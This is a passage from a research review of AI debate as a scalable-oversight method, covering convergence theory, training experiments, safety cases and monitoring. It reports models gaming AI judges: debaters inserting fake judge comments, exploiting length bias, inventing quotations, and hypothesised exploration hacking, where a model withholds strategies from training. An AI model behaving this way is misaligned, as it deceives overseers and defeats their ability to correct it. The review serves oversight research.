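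*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this case requires by restoring the AI system to a saved state before each question, so its answer can't depend on earlier questions. In the experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge, and the computation called it up to 67 million times. The checker needed a median of about 76 questions, but it ran faster than a direct calculation only when the computation called the classifier more than about seven million times.

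Rewinding still requires a robust argument, although it removes the need for a truthful opponent. It also fails if the AI system can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't reset. The computation has to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument during the debate.

The second case escapes the bound. If the black box is itself a polynomial of low degree, *How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol that queries it only once, however sensitive the computation is. The guarantee covers only provers without the computing power to break the protocol's cryptography. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the method could check computations that look things up in a large archive. To use it on human judgments, a developer would generally need to have already collected them all, or to replace them with a formula that predicts them. With a formula,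 the protocol would verify what follows from the predictions, and any mistakes in them would carry over into the verdict.

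## Whether training reaches the truthful equilibrium

Even if every equilibrium of a protocol is truthful, training may never reach one. Debaters improve in small steps against an opponent that is also changing, and they learn only from the arguments they try.

### Learning in circles

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which learning fails to settle. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match and loses 1 to him if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

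Suppose both start with heads and take turns switching to their best reply. Bob moves to tails, Alice follows him, Bob moves back to heads, and Alice follows him again, which returns them to the start. Over the cycle, each plays heads half the time, as in the equilibrium. But at every moment each makes a fixed choice that an opponent could beat every time.

Smaller steps don't help. Let a be Alice's probability of heads minus her probability of tails, and define b in the same way for Bob. Alice's expected payoff is ab, so she gains by moving a in the direction of b, while Bob gains by moving b in the opposite direction to a. If both adjust at once with step size s, the new values are

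a′ = a + sb and b′ = b − sa.

Squaring and adding gives a′² + b′² = (1 + s²)(a² + b²), so each step moves the players further from the equilibrium at a = b = 0. If s = 0.1 and Alice starts at 55% heads and Bob at 50%, their distance from equilibrium grows from 0.1 to 0.73 in 400 steps. Their average play stays close to equilibrium, though. Bob's value changes by −sa at each step, so his total change is −s times the sum of Alice's values. That change is at most 0.73 in size, so the average of a is within 0.73/(0.1 × 400), or about 0.02, of zero. The same reasoning gives about 0.02 for b.

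In the two-answer game with p above 1/2, debaters can't cycle like this because telling the truth has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The danger is greater when honesty is the better strategy only while the opponent can expose lies, as in the cycle that Irving and colleagues described.

### Learning when there are too many possible statements

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study learning in games where a move can be any sentence. They measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over T rounds by always using the single plan that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round is small, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

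Combined with the earlier test for untruthful equilibria, this limits how often a debater lies over the whole of training. If r is the sum of the two debaters' average regrets, the average error rate is at most (r + η)/c, where, as before, c is the weight on errors and η is the allowance for the critic's imperfect replies. With r = 0.02, η = 0.01 and c = 0.5, that is 6%. Lying must therefore be rare over the run, but the final model could still come from a period when it was common. A developer could instead deploy a version picked at random from the whole run. Its expected error rate would equal the average, but it would often be an early, less capable version.

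Standard learning methods need computation that grows with the number of possible moves, N. If a statement amounts to 1,000 binary choices, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each debater has an oracle, a routine that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even with an exact oracle, no efficient method can in general stop regret from growing with √N. Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best reply helps, because it makes the debater less predictable than the players who kept switching in matching pennies. Total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as √(T ln N). For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes about 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

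Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The debaters argued about 100 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and only the debaters could read the passages. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debates combined noisy feedback from the judge with random sampling of arguments (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because the study compared three noisy versions with the same control and didn't update any model's weights.

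### Arguments nobody tries

A trained model is at best a rough substitute for the oracle. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the arguments a model actually produces. Suppose a winning honest argument turns up once in a million attempts and training includes 100,000 attempts. There is about a 90% chance that the argument never appears, in which case the debater learns that the honest side loses on those questions. Training can then settle at a point where no small change helps either debater, even though a much better strategy exists.

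A small payoff gap makes learning harder even when the right argument appears. Suppose payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer comparing two strategies then needs 2/g² debates with each for a gain of g to be twice its standard error, which is 200 debates with each for a gain of 0.1. In the earlier four-level example of prover-estimator debate, training had to come within 0.007 of equilibrium when subclaims combined by majority and within 0.0002 when all of them were necessary. Detecting gains of those sizes takes about 41,000 and 50 million debates with each strategy, respectively. Training has to find the same small differences in equally noisy rewards, though it doesn't compare strategies explicitly.

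### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question is correct. Once the debate reaches a simple enough subclaim, a larger commercial model acts as an oracle. It checks several times whether the subclaim is true and takes the majority result.

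In the main experiment, Alice and Bob began as separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. After every iteration, Bob was trained to match the oracle's labels by minimising his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. (Giving a false claim a 90% chance adds 0.81 to the score, while giving a true one the same chance adds 0.01.) Alice was updated by reinforcement learning after every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

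Neither model made clear progress. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6. His Brier score lacked some of the worst spikes seen without training, but it didn't improve steadily. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Her divergence from the original model, which measures how far training had changed her output probabilities, stayed almost flat.

Guan and Hou also tried Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Bob's scores still fluctuated heavily, and Alice's average reward stayed near zero. The larger run took four days for 120 iterations. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support. Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%, even though he could read the passage.

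Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in equilibrium don't reliably produce honesty under gradient-based training, and they regard the failure as structural, not a result of small scale. The flat divergence suggests a simpler explanation, that Alice hardly changed during training. They say that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved much the same. Training that barely changed Alice can't show which equilibrium the protocol leads to. Their abstract describes agents that learn to exploit Bob's weaknesses, but the training curves don't show this. They also report no accuracy for the final answers, so there is no direct measure of whether the debates became more or less truthful.

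The game also differed from the one in the theory. In prover-estimator debate, Bob receives the negative of Alice's payoff, so his largest losses come from the subclaims she bets on. The Brier score used in training rewards honest probabilities too, but it weights all subclaims equally, regardless of her bets. It also needs an oracle's label for every subclaim it covers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. The training schedule was closer to the theory, which requires Bob to adapt faster than Alice.

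Guan and Hou worked from the 2025 version of the theory, whose main theorem contained an error that was corrected a month after they published. Their debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the protocol, but it shows that small models struggle with its basic tasks. Guan and Hou suggest first checking that the oracle's labels are consistent, and training Bob on a fixed set of good subclaims before he faces an Alice who adapts.

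### Debate training with larger models

Training has had more success with simpler protocols. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* fine-tuned debaters on QuALITY passages that the judge could read only in quotations. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate was the only method tested in which judge accuracy rose significantly as the debaters got stronger. But Carro and colleagues note in reviewing this work that when debaters don't have more information than the judge, debate hasn't consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly.

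In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained debaters without that advantage. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob then writes a short criticism. One model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both roles. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed throughout training and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

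| Training method | Peak accuracy of Alice's answers on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Debate with Bob | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. She had learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training without Bob, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments.

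Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, but this was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Lasting accuracy matters more than peak accuracy in practice, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

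The researchers also tested whether learning had settled by pairing versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. A steady win rate wouldn't have been enough evidence, because two debaters can keep changing while remaining evenly matched. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice about 40%. There was no clear sign of a cycle like the one in matching pennies, in which newer versions would keep beating recent opponents. But the comparison covered only 5% of training in either direction, so noise could have hidden a slow cycle. The comparison also couldn't reveal a strong argument that no version had tried.

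Bob did not learn to be honest, although some of his prompts included instructions to confirm correct solutions. His reward was higher when the judge rejected those solutions, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Any truthful equilibrium here therefore applies only to Alice's answers, and Bob's criticisms may be misleading.

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was swayed by length. If Bob wins whatever Alice says, she has no more reason to be right than at p = 1/2 in the two-answer game. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they stop Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which answers became more accurate while the critic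 increasingly misled the judge. In such cases better optimisation would make things worse, because exploiting the judge's weaknesses helps the critic win.

The judge may also be the reason accuracy levelled off below what training on the true answers achieved. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to recognise whether Alice's solutions were correct, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge.

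A further round of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. When the judge couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, her reply gave no advantage.

Finally, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to before. This is a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned and acts to preserve.

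### How good the critic has to be

Every proof that relies on a critic assumes that the critic replies well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a simple version of this requirement in coding and logic tasks, without training the debaters. Debate helped only when the critic recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

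It is less clear whether the critic has to keep learning. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026. To approximate training with less compute, it generated many arguments and selected those the judge rated highest. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters on 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual reasoning. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the critic's best arguments as well gave no significant further gain.

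Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary runs, where debating against a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only choose among arguments the model already produces, so Arcadia's critic was never tested against a debater that had spent thousands of training steps learning its blind spots. The experiment used only 28 problems, so it could also have missed a small benefit. A fixed critic might be enough at first but fail as the other debater improves, and a developer would discover this only by continuing to train.

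### What a safety case must show about convergence

Rewards that level off are the easiest evidence of convergence to collect. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues use this evidence for only one of three supporting claims:

1. Models with realistic computing power can play an approximate global equilibrium, where no alternative strategy would gain either debater much. The developer would need a proof of this for the protocol.
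2. Training has reached a local equilibrium. Evidence includes diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look reasonable.
3. This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

The third claim has the least support. Fast algorithms can find equilibria in Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that ordinary training will avoid getting stuck at a poor local solution.

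Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They call this view "mostly a hunch". For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Running more debates would help if the argument were merely rare, but it may not help here because the model controls how often the argument appears.

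A developer would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to obtain one reliably. One suggestion is to take the best of many samples from a trusted model as a minimum for what the model in training should have discovered. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would add. A third is to study models deliberately trained to hold back.

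Another of their proposals, which is easier to connect to the theory, is for the developer to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she hasn't been exploration hacking. The size of the fall also estimates how much Bob could still gain, and a second run with Bob frozen estimates how much Alice could. The earlier bound for approximate equilibria requires the sum of these two gains to be smaller than the payoff gap.

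Suppose the gap is 0.10, Bob gains 0.04 from further training, and Alice gains 0.03. The total of 0.07 is below the gap, but an undiscovered argument worth another 0.03 would remove the guarantee. The extra training only gives a lower bound on the possible gains, and a model that held back during the original training may hold back again. Using a different model for the extra training would make the test more convincing.

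Better exploration is useful only if the judge's verdicts are mostly right. A debater that explores more may find more ways to mislead a flawed judge, as Bob did when he had no word limit. Convergence can also be temporary, because a system may behave differently once people start using it. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the system through debate during deployment, and they restrict their argument to settings where a few errors can't do serious harm.

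### Signs to monitor

In prover-estimator debate, Alice's average payoff can be compared with a known threshold, her honest payoff, which was about 0.13 in the four-level majority example. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 10,000 debates estimates her payoff to within about 0.01. An average clearly below the threshold means training hasn't converged or Alice can't make sufficiently stable arguments. A high average is reassuring only if Bob is strong, because Alice can also raise her reward by learning to deceive. Training Bob further against a frozen Alice helps to show whether she has done so.

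A developer may also want to measure how much better a model scores by being honest than by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares a model's scores when it is told to argue for the true answer and for the false one. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. In a test on 100 school maths questions with one judge, honesty had a larger advantage under debate than under the alternatives, and the advantage grew with stronger debaters. But a model told to lie may lie badly. The payoff gap in the theory depends on the best available lie, so this measure can make a protocol look safer than it is.

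The developer should repeat the earlier test for a last-mover advantage during training, because debaters may learn to exploit the last word. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously, but they didn't train their debaters. Where a critic always speaks last, the developer can check how often verdicts change when the other debater gets a final reply.

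The most direct check is **the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers**. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows how misleading the judge's approval can be without this check. It trained a model with 4 billion parameters to win an AI judge's approval on school maths problems, without a debate. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. Adding more judges wouldn't have solved the problem. After one round of training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they hadn't unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of the three had accepted.

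The judge's two kinds of error are worth tracking separately. More accepted false answers suggest that Alice is fooling the judge, and more rejected true answers suggest that Bob is. Overall accuracy can hide both problems. For example, if Alice is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also 75% accurate. Rather than accuracy, Kenton and colleagues used the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which fell steadily without Bob and held up much longer with him.

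The developer also has to test the particular judge that will supervise training. When Carro and colleagues ran a version of their experiment without instructing the AI judges to hold a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

If a random sample of 300 questions with known answers turns up no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below about 1%. The debaters must not be able to recognise these questions as tests. Even then, the result may not carry over to questions without known answers, which are the ones for which an overseer most needs debate.
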